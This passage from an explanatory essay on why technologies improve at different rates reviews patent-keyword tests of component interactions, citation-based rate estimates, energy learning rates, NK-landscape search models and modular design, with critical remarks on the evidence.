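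Progress can be exponential even with a constant number of attempts a year, but only if designs with enormously high performance are common. Jones derives the required tail of the performance distribution, in which the chance that a design exceeds performance x is 1/log x. One design in ten would then exceed about 22,000, and one in a hundred would exceed a number with 44 digits. He presents this as an illustration of the method, not a realistic model of growth.

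A more serious objection to the recipes model is the amount of work it implies. Adding one ingredient to a cookbook of 100 ingredients means evaluating another 10³⁰ recipes. Jones replies that researchers may discard bad ideas almost at once and spend time only on the good ones, much as chess grandmasters find strong moves without examining every possibility. There are also few new best recipes to deal with, because each added ingredient doubles the cookbook, which produces an average of 0.69 new records under the record rule.

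That average is small, but researchers have to recognise which few recipes are worth attention. Blind search can't do this, so the model implicitly assumes that researchers already know a good deal about what will work. If they had to test every recipe, and the number of tests grew only exponentially, an exponential tail would give a constant absolute gain each year, so percentage growth would approach zero.

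Jones points out that the flow of valuable ideas has grown, as thin tails require. Breakthrough patents, which Kelly and colleagues identified by analysing patent texts, rose about fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and roughly eightfold from 1980 to 2002. The rise was uneven, with a sharp drop in the Second World War and little change from 1950 to 1980. Academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970. This growth supports thin tails over Kortum's Pareto tail, but it is little evidence of whether researchers effectively search all 2^N recipes.

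### Whether ideas can stand in for attempts

In Jones's combinatorial model, 2^n is the number of recipes researchers have already evaluated, whereas in Basnet and Magee's it is the upper limit on a pool of ideas that fills gradually. Basnet and Magee then use the size of that pool as the number of attempts, m, in the model of McNerney and colleagues, because they reason that each attempt introduces one idea into a product.

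Under this assumption, an idea for a better microscope counts as an attempt to improve a furnace. Counting only the ideas relevant to furnaces would not change the furnace's rate of improvement unless their share of all ideas rose or fell over time. If only one idea in a hundred were relevant, attempts would still grow at rate g, and the furnace would improve at the same percentage rate from a lower starting point.

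The number of attempts per idea matters more. If engineers tried every pair of ideas from the pool in a product, attempts would grow as the square of the pool, and the rate of improvement would double. But the thousandth combination of the same ten principles may closely resemble earlier ones, so engineers would learn less from it than from an independent draw, and counting ideas would overstate the effective number of attempts.

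Basnet and Magee's second substitution is harder to defend. They take McNerney and colleagues' equation, in which performance grows as m^(1/d) after m attempts, and replace performance with the number of successful ideas. With d = 1, this would make successes proportional to attempts, but under the record rule they grow only with the logarithm of m. Growth is still logarithmic with more interactions, because the chance of success still falls in proportion to 1/m in the long run.

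The formula A × g/d can still hold despite this problem if the power law describes the design variable instead of the number of successes. Suppose random redesign shrinks the width of a chip's features as m^(−1/d), and performance rises with the cube of the reduction. Performance then grows as m^(3/d), which gives the same formula.

This version also connects A with the difficulty exponent γ. If feature widths are evenly distributed down to zero, the chance of a width below s is proportional to s. Cost per computation is proportional to s³, so the chance of a cost below c is proportional to c^(1/3). Then γ is 1/3 and 1/(γd) is 3/d. In this case A is 1/γ, so a high A means that very cheap designs are common. It may thus be possible to estimate γ from physics instead of fitting it to a learning curve, although the assumption about widths would still need evidence.

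Basnet and Magee also cite a study by Benson and Magee that found no correlation between a technology's rate of improvement and its number of patents or rate of patenting. Basnet and Magee interpret this as evidence for a shared pool that improves all technologies. But the finding could also fit a separate search for each technology. Two such searches would produce the same percentage rate of improvement if attempts grew equally fast in both, even if one had ten times as many attempts every year. Researchers would have to compare technologies in which effort grew at different rates to tell the two explanations apart.

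## Do technologies with more interactions improve more slowly?

The design-structure model and the model of combining ideas that builds on it make the same testable prediction. If a change in one technology affects twice as many components as a change in another, and the two are otherwise alike, the first should improve at half the yearly rate of the second. The main difficulty in testing this is measuring how strongly the components of real technologies interact.

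### A test with patent keywords

In 2017, Basnet and Magee ran the most direct test, using 27 technological domains that improve by 3% to 65% a year. A domain is a set of products that perform one function using one body of knowledge. Batteries and flywheels both store energy, for example, but count as separate domains.

Basnet and Magee used patents to measure interactions because patents exist for every domain over several decades, and their background sections often describe the faults of earlier designs. The more obvious method would be to draw a design structure matrix for each domain, but Basnet and Magee knew of only one published matrix for a domain with a known rate of improvement. Researchers build these matrices by interviewing the engineers responsible for each part, which takes a lot of work for a product like a jet engine and may be impossible for one designed thirty years ago.

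In a pilot study, two researchers read 60 patents, 12 from each of five domains: batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar panels and CT scanners. They looked for passages describing conflicts between two functions, dependence between parts, or harmful side effects. In one passage, liquid leaking from a capacitor could damage nearby electronics, so the capacitor needs a seal.

From their reading, the researchers listed 30 words that might signal an interaction. They counted these in 430 more patents and kept eight that were common and not tied to one technology. They rejected "corrosion", for instance, because it would never appear in patents from many domains. They then dropped two of the eight.

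| Word | Share of uses that described an interaction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| overcome | 98% | kept |
| parasitic | 97% | dropped, because 12 domains never used it |
| undesirable | 94% | kept |
| prevent | 83% | kept |
| disadvantage | 81% | kept |
| requirement | 75% | kept |
| failure | 72% | kept |
| problem | 58% | dropped, because it often described something else |

Basnet and Magee calculated the six remaining words' share of all words in the titles, abstracts, backgrounds and summaries of about 100 highly cited patents per domain. They assumed that this share is proportional to connectivity, d, so the rate of improvement should rise with the inverse of the share. The correlation between the rate and the inverse share was 0.56 (p = 0.002).

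The keyword measure accounts for 31% of the variation in improvement rates (0.56 squared). This figure is imprecise because there are only 27 domains. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.77, or from 5% to 60% of the variation. Basnet and Magee also calculated the correlation in 20 random groups of 14 domains and got values from 0.41 to 0.81, so one or two unusual domains don't explain the result. But every group used the same keywords, so this check could not reveal a fault in the keywords.

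Even if the theory is right, the correlation should be well below 1, because scaling also affects the rate of improvement, as Basnet (2016) explains in a doctoral thesis. If interactions and scaling were independent and each explained half the variation, the correlation would be 0.71 even with a perfect measure of interactions. Random errors in the keyword count would reduce it further. The modest correlation is therefore not evidence against the model, though it would also fit if interactions mattered only a little.

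### What the keywords may be counting

The percentages in the table come from the same 60 patents that the researchers used to find the words, and those patents cover only five of the 27 domains. A check on new patents from other domains would probably give lower percentages. The percentages also leave out interactions that patents describe in other words. Suppose aircraft and scanners had the same number of interactions, but aircraft patents used one of the six words for half of them and scanner patents for only a tenth. Aircraft would then appear to have five times as many interactions as scanners.

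The keyword "prevent" does not always refer to an interaction between components. A seal may prevent a leak from damaging other components, but a guard may prevent an injury and a lock may prevent theft. Engineers who design dangerous machines have more to prevent, whether or not the components interact strongly. Aircraft had the highest keyword count of any domain, which could reflect strong interactions, a concern with safety, or both.

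Slow improvement might also cause a high keyword count, so the correlation could be real but with the cause reversed. If a fault persists for decades, one inventor after another will describe it as a disadvantage to overcome. In a fast-moving field, a fault may disappear before many patents mention it.

The ranking of domains is only partly what an engineer would expect. After aircraft, the highest counts were for electric power transmission, flywheels, electrical telecommunications and milling machines. CT scanners, superconductors, MRI scanners and one type of 3D printing had the lowest. Yet Basnet and Magee mention the MRI machine, along with the jet engine, as so complex that drawing its matrix would take a lot of work. Both can be true, because a machine can have many parts and few interactions, but MRI would be a good case for comparing the keywords with a real matrix.

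Basnet and Magee also conclude that the data support the inverse relationship in the model. This claim is stronger than the correlation justifies, since many other downward-sloping curves could fit such scattered data. The assumption that the keyword count is proportional to d also fails for simple technologies. Connectivity includes the component itself, so it can't be lower than 1, whereas a keyword count can approach zero. Using the inverse of the count would imply nearly infinite rates of improvement for technologies with almost no interactions.

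### Interdependence and the usefulness of inventions

Fleming and Sorenson (2001) used patents to test an idea taken from NK landscapes. They studied about 17,000 US patents granted in May and June 1990. The patent office places each patent in one or more narrow subclasses of technology, which Fleming and Sorenson treated as the invention's components. They inferred that a subclass was easy to combine if inventors had already combined it with many others.

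A subclass's score is the number of other subclasses it has appeared with, divided by the number of earlier patents in it. A patent's interdependence is the number of its subclasses divided by the sum of their scores. Suppose two subclasses each have 100 earlier patents and have appeared with 80 others. Each scores 0.8, and a patent combining them has an interdependence of 2/1.6, or 1.25. If each had appeared with only 10 others, each would score 0.1 and the patent's interdependence would be 10.

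Fleming and Sorenson measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. Usefulness rose with interdependence up to an intermediate level, then fell. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing (2016), in *Innovation through exaptation and its determinants*, explain why both extremes could be bad. With too many interdependencies, inventors spend their effort on knock-on effects. With very few, the technology usually has fixed rules about how parts fit together, and these rules exclude some designs that might have been better.

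An inverted U resembles the behaviour of NK landscapes, where a few interactions can raise the best performance that local search reaches. The inverted U fits the basic design-structure model less well, because in that model a higher d never helps if all components have the same connectivity. But the study differs from both models, because its components are areas of knowledge instead of parts of a product, and its outcome is the usefulness of single inventions. A technology could produce highly cited inventions but improve slowly because they are rare. Inventors may also have left two subclasses uncombined because they saw no use for the combination, not because combining them was difficult.

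Measures of this kind can at least track interdependence over time. *Industries' Potential for Interdependency and Profitability* uses 1.93 million patents to estimate how the interdependence of knowledge changed within 135 industries, but it compares these estimates with profits rather than rates of technological improvement.

### Better predictions from citations

Patent citations predict improvement rates more accurately than the interaction keywords do. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, combined the importance of a domain's patents with their immediacy, which roughly means how often and how soon later patents cite them. They report that this measure also had good predictive power more than ten years ahead.

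Triulzi, Alstott and Magee later found that the centrality of patents was a still better predictor. A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. They compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in randomly rewired networks that kept features such as the number of citations it gave and received, so a patent did not score highly just because it was old or heavily cited.

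| Study | Patent measure | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basnet and Magee | Inverse count of interaction words | 0.56 | 31% |
| Benson and Magee | Importance and immediacy of patents | 0.76 | 58% |
| Triulzi, Alstott and Magee | Centrality in the citation network | 0.8 | 64% |

The last comparison uses the logarithm of the improvement rate, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Researchers also tried several citation measures on roughly 30 technologies and then emphasised the best one, which tends to make a predictor look better than it would on new data.

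Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended the method to 1,757 domains containing 97% of the US patents they studied. Apart from a small statistical correction, their formula is

yearly rate = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

where X is the average centrality of a domain's patents on a scale from 0 to 1. An X of 0.5 gives a rate of about 15% a year, and 0.6 gives about 29%. The estimates range from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for a domain of network management software. The highest estimates are hard to check, because the fastest domains are mostly software, where researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods.

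Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies with central patents may improve faster because they benefit from more advances in other fields. This explanation competes with the formula A × g/d, in which the idea growth rate, g, is the same for every technology. If some technologies receive useful ideas faster than others, they could improve at different rates even if their interactions were identical.

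The two explanations could also be connected. A technology whose parts interact little may absorb ideas from other fields more easily, because engineers can use a new idea without redesigning everything else. Centrality would then be high partly because d was low. Alternatively, a technology may improve quickly first and then attract inventors from other fields, who cite its patents. Singh and colleagues mention the possibility that other technologies make wide use of the ones that improve fastest.

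A regression on the same domains that included keywords, centrality and scaling together would help separate these explanations. But if the keyword effect disappeared once centrality was included, interactions could still matter, because low interaction might be what made the patents central. With about 30 domains, the estimates would also be imprecise.

### Microchips and machines that handle power

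Engineering offers a reason to expect technologies to differ in how their parts interact. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2005) compares microchips with machines that handle large amounts of power, such as engines and aircraft. Whitney estimates that about 300 people could design a microprocessor with three million elements and bring it to full production in three years. An aircraft with three million parts might take 5,000 people five years, about 28 times as much work.

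Whitney attributes the difference mainly to power. A logic element in a chip only has to pass on a signal, so designers can make it draw almost no power from the element before it. They do this by giving connected elements electrical impedances that differ by a factor of perhaps a million or more. The element then behaves almost the same whatever it is connected to, so engineers can test it once and reuse it in many designs.

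An aircraft engine designer cannot do this. A turbine has to deliver its power efficiently to whatever it drives, so the two must match, and changing one affects how the other works. Whitney remarks that if a turbine and propeller were as mismatched as the parts of a chip, one would be the size of a house and the other the size of a small fan.

Side effects are also harder to contain at high power. A chip that uses five volts can treat anything below half a volt as zero, which removes small errors. But a jet engine's rotor needs balancing to within about 0.01%, or it may destroy itself. Mechanical parts also often do several jobs. The case of a car's automatic transmission, for example, holds the fluid, carries loads, reduces noise and keeps the gears in position. Separate parts for each job would make the car heavier and larger, so engineers accept the extra interactions.

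This account fits the rapid improvement of chips and the slower improvement of engines, but it does not isolate the effect of interactions, because chips also benefit much more from favourable scaling. Whitney compared the difficulty of design, not yearly improvement. His distinction also does not hold for every domain in the keyword study, since electrical telecommunications, which mainly handles signals, had one of the highest counts.

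Chips might provide a better test because they have changed over time. Whitney argued in 2005 that, as chips used more power, heat from one part increasingly affected others, so designers could no longer choose elements separately from the system. If d rose and scaling stayed the same, the model predicts slower improvement. But a slowdown after 2005 would not be clear evidence for the model, because the rise in heat could also mean that chips were approaching a physical limit.

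### Energy technologies

Clean energy researchers have found a similar contrast between solar panels and nuclear power plants. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) reviewed published experience rates, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. They attribute differences in these rates to the complexity of a technology's design and how much builders have to adapt it to each site or customer. The comparison covered 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi, Malhotra's university.

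In an interview with David Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt judged design complexity by asking whether engineers who change one component have to change many others, and whether they know how. A phone still works with a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with much longer blades could fall apart. Malhotra and Schmidt call solar panels simple, wind turbines design-intensive and nuclear plants complex.

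This is close to the meaning of connectivity in the design-structure model, but the classification relies partly on judgement. Researchers who already know that solar panels became cheap and nuclear plants did not could unintentionally classify them to fit those outcomes. Malhotra and Schmidt call for a more systematic and replicable way to measure complexity.

Other differences between the technologies also matter. Factories make solar panels in huge numbers and can try changes continually, whereas a builder of nuclear plants may wait years to apply a lesson to the next plant. Small size, low complexity and fast learning tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Haas (2022) concludes that modularity and uniformity are both essential for high learning rates in energy technologies, with solar panels as the main example.

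Complexity in manufacturing may even speed up improvement. Schmidt told Roberts that then-unpublished research suggested some manufacturing complexity was necessary for rapid learning. A stone axe takes only a few steps to make, so there is little to improve, while a solar panel takes hundreds. In *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024), a study of battery costs, complicated processes such as making cathode material and assembling cells had higher learning rates than simpler ones such as making metal foil. The study relates this complexity to the number of settings workers must control, but describes the link as anecdotal.

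These findings do not necessarily contradict the design-structure model. A process can have hundreds of steps and still have a low d if workers can change each step separately. But the model does not predict that more steps will speed up long-run learning, because the number of components does not affect its exponent. If further research confirms the pattern, explaining it will require an addition to the model, perhaps that simple processes run out of possible improvements sooner.

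A single learning rate for a whole technology can also hide different causes of improvement. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) points out that solar modules became cheaper mainly through better designs, automation and large-scale manufacturing. Cost reductions in the other parts of a solar power system depended more on system design and on installers' experience, which may not spread from one country to another. An analyst who compared whole solar systems with nuclear plants could mistake a difference in installation for a difference in design complexity.

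### The attempts that nobody counts

A more basic problem with all these comparisons is that the models describe improvement per attempt, while researchers observe improvement per year or per unit produced. If attempts grow by 5% a year in one industry and 15% in another, the second will improve three times as fast in the long run even if d is the same in both. Researchers could wrongly attribute the difference to interactions.

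Magee and colleagues tested cumulative production, patents and revenue as measures of effort, and found that the estimated exponent depends on which one is used. Suppose a product's performance per dollar grows at 10% a year, its cumulative production at 20% and its patents at 5%. The improvement exponent is 10/20, or 0.5, if attempts are measured by production, and 10/5, or 2, if they are measured by patents. If γ is 1, an exponent of 0.5 implies that each change affects two components. An exponent of 2 implies that each change affects half a component, which is impossible because a change always affects at least the component being changed.

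Patents also undercount attempts, because inventors rarely patent their failures. Magee and colleagues found that some domains kept improving exponentially although their patent counts did not grow exponentially. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that long-run improvement does not depend on effort. But a search model such as Kortum's can also produce steady productivity growth with a roughly constant number of patents a year. If so, patents would be a poor count of attempts, but they would not be evidence against the model.

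Production is easier to count, but it can be both a cause and a result of improvement. When a product becomes cheaper, more people buy it, and the higher sales pay for more research. Singh and colleagues cite work by William Nordhaus on why it is statistically difficult to separate learning from progress that would have happened anyway. They also cite a study by Lafond and colleagues of military production in the Second World War, in which growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to falling costs.

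Research spending includes failed attempts, and the cost of an attempt varies greatly. Testing a software change may take seconds, while testing a new turbine blade may take months. If attempts become more expensive as a technology matures, the same spending buys fewer of them, and progress per dollar falls even if progress per attempt does not. Research from Jessika Trancik's laboratory, as the Environmental Defense Fund summarises it, suggests that research spending may still reduce costs long after a technology reaches the market.

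In some other fields, researchers can observe the attempts themselves. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) studies people and groups who try again after failing. According to the paper, search models explain the power laws in these repeated attempts, but not why some searchers follow a different path from others. Even a correct count of attempts may therefore not be enough if searchers differ in how they learn from failure.

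### What a decisive test would need

The most useful test of whether reducing the connectivity between components changes a technology's long-term rate of improvement, as McNerney and colleagues suggest it may, would follow the same technology through several generations of design. Scaling and the difficulty exponent, γ, differ less between an engine and its earlier versions than between an engine and a microchip. Researchers would draw a matrix for each generation at the same level of detail, preferably without knowing how fast that generation improved, and then calculate its design complexity, d*.

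Researchers would also need a count of attempts that included failures, which companies' records of prototypes, test runs and proposed design changes could provide. Trials that changed a single component without affecting others could give a separate estimate of γ, so researchers would not have to choose its value to fit the learning curve.

With γ equal to 1, reducing d* from 3 to 2 should mean that each doubling of attempts cuts costs by 29% instead of 21%. In the simplified engine described earlier, improvement should speed up if engineers stop changes to the flame from affecting the cooling, but not if they stop changes to the blades from affecting it. More investment, stronger demand or better scaling could also speed up improvement, but none of these should depend on which of the two interactions engineers removed.

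## Searching with knowledge of the design, and redesigning it

Engineers rarely choose changes at random. Before they build a new turbine blade, they calculate the stresses, run simulations and look up what went wrong with earlier blades. This is guided search, which uses theory, data or simulation to choose what to try. Engineers can also change the design itself by separating components that interfere with one another or by adding new components. Models of blind search through a fixed design leave out both abilities.

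### A simplified map of the landscape

In *Looking forward and looking backward*, Gavetti and Levinthal (2000) simulated firms that have a rough idea of an NK landscape before they start to search. A firm's mental map covers only some of the N components. For each combination of settings for those components, the map gives the average performance of all the designs that contain it. The firm moves straight to the combination with the highest average, however many components it has to change, and then improves the design by local search.

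The three-component engine from the NK example shows how this can help. The best design uses the new flame, blades and cooling and scores 0.77, but local search can also stop at the all-old design, which scores 0.60. Suppose the firm's map covers only the flame and the blades. Designs with the new flame and blades average 0.65 across the two cooling systems, and no other combination of flame and blades averages above 0.48. The firm therefore adopts the new flame and blades, and local search adds the new cooling if it is missing.

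The table gives a firm's chance of reaching the best design by local search if it starts from a random design and picks at random among the available improvements.

| What the map covers | What the firm adopts first | Chance of reaching the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind local search) | Nothing | 69% |
| Cooling | Nothing, because both versions average 0.48 | 69% |
| Flame, which the firm may later change back | New flame | 81% |
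| Flame, which the firm then keeps | New flame | 100% |
| Flame and blades | New flame and new blades | 100% |

A map of a single component is enough here if the firm sticks to it. A firm that doesn't may add the new flame, find that the old one works better with the old blades, and go back to the all-old design. Gavetti and Levinthal likewise found that crude maps help both by setting where local search starts and by limiting it afterwards. When they let weaker firms die out, firms with maps tended to take over. They also report that firms that replaced their map during the search did much worse than firms that kept it, so changing maps can be dangerous even though it sometimes helps.

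The value of a map depends on how strongly components interact. With K = 0, local search always reaches the best design, so a map can only reduce the number of attempts. At the other extreme, if ten components all affect one another and the map covers three of them, each of its eight regions contains 128 unrelated designs, whose average performance is always close to 0.5. The best region averages only about 0.51, whereas local search reaches about 0.65 from any starting point. A simplified map can improve the final design only between these extremes, where components interact enough to create local optima but a design's performance still helps predict that of similar designs.

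These maps are also unusually reliable. They leave out some components but give correct averages for the rest, whereas real engineers can be wrong about the components they consider. *The Value of Moderate Obsession* models a cruder kind of guidance. Each firm has a fixed preferred direction, which may come from real insight or from stubbornness, and weighs it against the gains available nearby. On rugged landscapes, firms that gave the preferred direction a moderate weight did better than those that ignored it. Chip makers followed such a direction in their long pursuit of ever smaller circuits.

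The firms in that model can move only one step at a time, even if they know where they want to go. The cash register maker NCR bought an electronics company in 1953, but it didn't switch its own machines from mechanical to electronic until many years later, in a severe competitive crisis. Gavetti and Levinthal's firms, by contrast, can make any change that appears on their map.

A searcher without a map can still look several changes ahead. Hovhannisian (2004), in *Modeling Directed Local Search Strategies on Technology Landscapes*, compares this to chess, where a good player considers several moves and follows each for several turns. His simulated firms change one component at a time but will accept a temporarily worse design on the way to a better one. In the engine example, a firm with the all-old design would have to look three changes ahead.

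The number of designs to evaluate grows quickly as a firm looks further ahead. With 20 components, 20 designs are one change away and 1,350 are within three changes. In Hovhannisian's *Breadth and depth of search on a technology landscape*, firms could reach the best design without perfect foresight, even when every component affected every other. When firms competed, those with less foresight sometimes won because they adjusted faster.

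### Science as a map

Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, argue that scientific knowledge helps inventors find useful combinations of components more directly and avoid fruitless ones, and that it encourages them to continue after failures. They conclude that this knowledge helps most when the components are strongly coupled.

One possible reason comes from the design-structure model. Suppose theory makes each attempt ten times as likely to turn up a very cheap version of any given component. Attempts then succeed ten times as often if a change affects only one component, but 1,000 (10³) times as often if it affects three, because all three new costs have to be low together. With a difficulty exponent γ of 1, the knowledge eventually cuts the product's cost to a tenth in both cases. To match this, a blind searcher would need ten times as many attempts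 in the first case and 1,000 times as many in the second.

This calculation assumes that theory is equally informative about coupled and separate components. Theory is often less informative about coupled components, because interactions are what engineers find hardest to predict. For example, engineers may be able to use a theory of combustion to design a better flame, but not to predict how that flame will affect the cooling.

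Fleming and Sorenson tested their argument with patents, which show more about how science helps inventors find good designs than about how it helps them avoid bad ones. If a calculation persuades an engineer not to build a faulty blade, there is usually no patent. Inventors who use science may also have more money or better equipment, which would make their patents more valuable even if science did not improve their choice of what to try.

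The practical advice depends on what a company wants. *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, contrasts the gentle hills of modular products with the high, craggy peaks of tightly coupled ones. Dell could stay on the hills and compete through low-cost manufacturing, but Apple needed the peaks, where using science as a map reduces the risk.

### How people search

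Laboratory experiments let researchers see every attempt, including failures. Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, asked people to search NK landscapes of different complexity. In a game with ten tiles and 1,024 possible designs, players changed 2.65 tiles per attempt on average. They stayed close to the current design after a success and gradually tried larger changes after failures.

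This resembles the rule of Kauffman and colleagues, who advise firms to search far from a poor design and near a good one. The players followed it imperfectly, tending to give up on small improvements too early. The number of interactions affected how they searched only indirectly, by changing how often they succeeded or failed.

The values in an NK landscape are random, so players have no general pattern to discover. Vuculescu (2017), in *Searching far away from the lamp-post*, gave players a puzzle with a pattern they could discover. They set each of eight tiles to one of two positions, which gives 256 possible designs, and had 25 attempts to find the best. They saw a score after each attempt but did not know the rule behind it.

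The rule is called hierarchical exclusive-or (H-XOR). A pair of tiles scores points if the two differ, as in 01 or 10. A group of four scores more if its second pair reverses the first, as in 0110. All eight score the most if the second group of four reverses the first, as in 01101001. This design and its opposite are the two best. Someone who tried 25 different designs at random would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one of them.

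Local search does badly on this puzzle because, once all four pairs are right, changing any single tile breaks a pair and lowers the score. Only two of the 16 (2⁴) designs with all four pairs right are the best. A player with 01010101, for example, has to reverse whole pairs to make progress. Vuculescu found that players made small changes and random jumps, but as they learned about the puzzle, they also made moves that fitted its structure.

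In *Cognitive microfoundations of search*, Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi analysed 7,223 moves by 375 people playing the same game. Of these moves, 52.7% changed one tile, 18.4% changed two tiles in a way that fitted the rule, and 28.7% were other, apparently undirected changes. The 18.4% is an uncertain measure of insight because it includes lucky guesses and leaves out moves based on a mistaken theory of the puzzle.

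In a smaller part of the study, 39 players took cognitive tests. Those who scored higher on learning and memory made more moves that fitted the structure (p = 0.018). This supports the idea that they had learned the rule, but the researchers compared such moves with seven test scores. If none of the scores mattered, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about 12%, assuming the tests were independent.

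*Human search in a fitness landscape* (Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that changes whole groups of tiles in the H-XOR puzzle, based on a list of the moves human players had made. The landscape was much smoother for this program than for one that changes single tiles, although each design had the same score for both. Whether a design is a local optimum therefore depends on which changes the searcher can make.

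Larger changes do not always help. A searcher that always changes exactly two tiles can never get from a design with an even number of 1s to one with an odd number, so it cannot reach half of the designs. The program that changed groups did well because its moves matched the puzzle, and its developers had chosen those moves after studying people who tried to solve it. The result shows how valuable knowledge of a pattern can be, but not how easily a searcher would find one in an engine.

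The experiments also leave open how long people should persist. Billinger and colleagues found that players abandoned small improvements too soon, while Vuculescu's simulations suggested that quickly leaving an unsuccessful path can improve results on harder problems. Both findings can be right, since persistence helps only if better designs are nearby.

People in these experiments found and used some structure, but they also made many undirected changes. They had only minutes to learn an artificial puzzle, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well experienced engineers would do.

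### Splitting a design into modules

Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its components interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. An engineer can then work on one group at a time and mostly ignore the others. A module is such a group, with few links to the rest of the design.

Splitting a design problem into independent parts greatly reduces the number of designs to test. Suppose a technology has 20 components with two versions each. Testing every combination takes 1,048,576 trials. If the technology consists of four independent modules of five components, it takes 32 trials per module, or 128 in all. If every component is independent, it takes 40.

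In *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*, Frenken, Marengo and Valente turn this into a measure of a problem's complexity. They look for the finest split of the components into groups that engineers can optimise separately and still be sure of reaching the best design. They call the size of the largest group the cover size. It is 1 if the components are independent. The three-component engine has a cover size of 3, because no smaller group has a setting that is best whatever the other components are.

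Few real technologies split perfectly into independent parts, so Frenken and colleagues also consider approximate splits. Separating components that interact may rule out the best design, but it gives a good one much sooner. When speed matters, a searcher who uses an imperfect split may do better than one who insists on the best design.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explained in *Design Rules* (2000) how engineers deliberately create modules. The engineers first set rules for how the parts will fit together, and each team can then change its own module freely as long as it follows those rules. For example, a computer maker can replace a disk drive without redesigning the processor if both follow the same standard.

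Modules also let engineers keep successes and discard failures separately. Suppose a new version of a whole product is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and the difference is normally distributed. If the firm keeps the new version only when it is better, it gains 0.4 standard deviations on average. If the product instead has four independent modules that contribute equally to this variation, and the firm tries one new version of each, the expected gain is 0.2 standard deviations per module, or 0.8 in total. In general, the gain grows with the square root of the number of modules, if the firm can afford to test them all.

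Splitting the design work too far can prevent improvement altogether. The engine with the new flame but the old blades and cooling has a performance of 0.43. Suppose one team works on the flame and another on the blades. The flame team calculates that going back to the old flame would raise performance to 0.60, and the blade team that adding the new blades would raise it to 0.53. If both make their changes at once, the engine has the old flame and the new blades, and its performance falls to 0.37.

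The flame team now sees that the new flame would help, and the blade team sees that the old blades would. Both teams act again, and the engine returns to its original design. They could repeat this cycle forever, even though each team's calculations are correct if the other team changes nothing. Hovhannisian likewise points out that simultaneous changes leave each team relying on outdated information.

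Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal studied this trade-off in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (2004) by simulating designers who do not know the correct way to split a design into modules. A design with too few modules loses the benefits of parallel work, while one with too many can become unstable. According to Hovhannisian, they found that in the long run designers lose less by integrating too much than by splitting too far. One reason could be that an integrated team tests each change on the whole design, so it notices damage to other components that a team responsible for one small module might miss.

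Designers can also start with part of the problem and gradually add the rest. Baumann and Siggelkow, in *Dealing with Complexity*, describe how Team New Zealand designed a yacht for the America's Cup. The team first concentrated on the hull, with only simple variations of the keel, and ignored the mast and sails until it had a sound hull.

In their NK simulations, designers who widened their search in steps often ended with better designs than those who considered everything from the start. The early steps could be large as long as the later ones were small. Designers also did better when they began with the components that affect many others and left those that depend on many others until last. For the engine in the design structure matrix, that would mean starting with the flame and finishing with the cooling.

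Ignoring part of the design can help because the team accepts changes that a complete test would have rejected, which may let it escape a poor local optimum. The designers in the simulation still had to consider every component by the end. They also needed more time, so the advantage could disappear under a tight deadline.

### What splitting a design can lose

Physics limits how far engineers can separate some components. They can put a turbine and the propeller it drives in separate modules, designed by different teams, but the two must still match, as Whitney showed by comparing microchips and engines. Hovhannisian notes that splitting a design like this means ignoring some of its links, and the loss depends on how important those links are.

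A modular split that removes interactions can also rule out the best designs. Interactions let two components perform better together than either could alone, and a modular design loses these gains along with the conflicts. In large NK landscapes, the best design performs at about 0.67 if the components are independent and about 0.82 if they all affect one another.

Whether a searcher can benefit from the higher peak depends on the number of components and attempts. With 20 fully interacting components, about one random design in 200 performs better than 0.67, so a searcher could overtake the best modular design after a few hundred random attempts. With 100 components, fewer than one design in 200 million is that good. The modular landscape is then much better for most searchers.

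A compromise is to keep components together in small groups and separate the groups. An aircraft maker might fix the rules for how the engine attaches to the wing, then let one team optimise the whole engine. The team can then try unusual combinations of engine parts, but not ones that would require a different wing.

Companies may have other reasons to keep a design integrated. Jan Rivkin argued in 2000 that competitors find it very hard to copy a strategy with many interdependent parts, because getting a few of them wrong can ruin the result. A firm could therefore profit from interactions between parts even if they slow its own improvement.

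### Adding a component

A design that is a local optimum may stop being one when engineers add a component. The all-old engine has a performance of 0.60. Adding only the hotter flame lowers this to 0.43 because the flame damages the old blades, which cuts the flame's contribution to 0.2. If engineers then invent a ceramic coating that slightly improves even the old engine and lets the old blades withstand the heat, the hotter flame contributes 0.9, as it does with the new blades. Leaving out the coating's own small contribution, the engine with the new flame now has a performance of 0.67, so adding the flame improves the design.

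The old designs are unchanged, but each now also has a coated version. Adding a component with two versions doubles the number of designs, and a peak in the old landscape may lie next to a better design in the new one. That design may also be a local optimum, so the engineers might later need a second new component.

The more parts of a refined design a new component disturbs, the less likely it is to help. Suppose each existing part contributes 0.65, and a new component replaces some of these contributions with random numbers between 0 and 1. If it replaces two, their total rises about 25% of the time, compared with only about 1% if it replaces twenty.

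This helps explain a result by Lee Altenberg that Frenken and colleagues cite. As a system gains components, its local optima tend to improve more when K, the number of interactions per component, is low. Frenken and colleagues infer that only systems with low K can be expected to grow large. Large technologies may therefore have relatively few interactions per component because highly coupled ones did not grow large.

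Adding a component can also make existing components less dependent on each other. An automatic controller that adjusts the cooling to the temperature might let engineers change the flame without redesigning the cooling system. The engine would have more components but fewer important interactions. In the design-structure model, it would have a lower design complexity, d*, and improve faster in the long run.

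### Limits on cleverness

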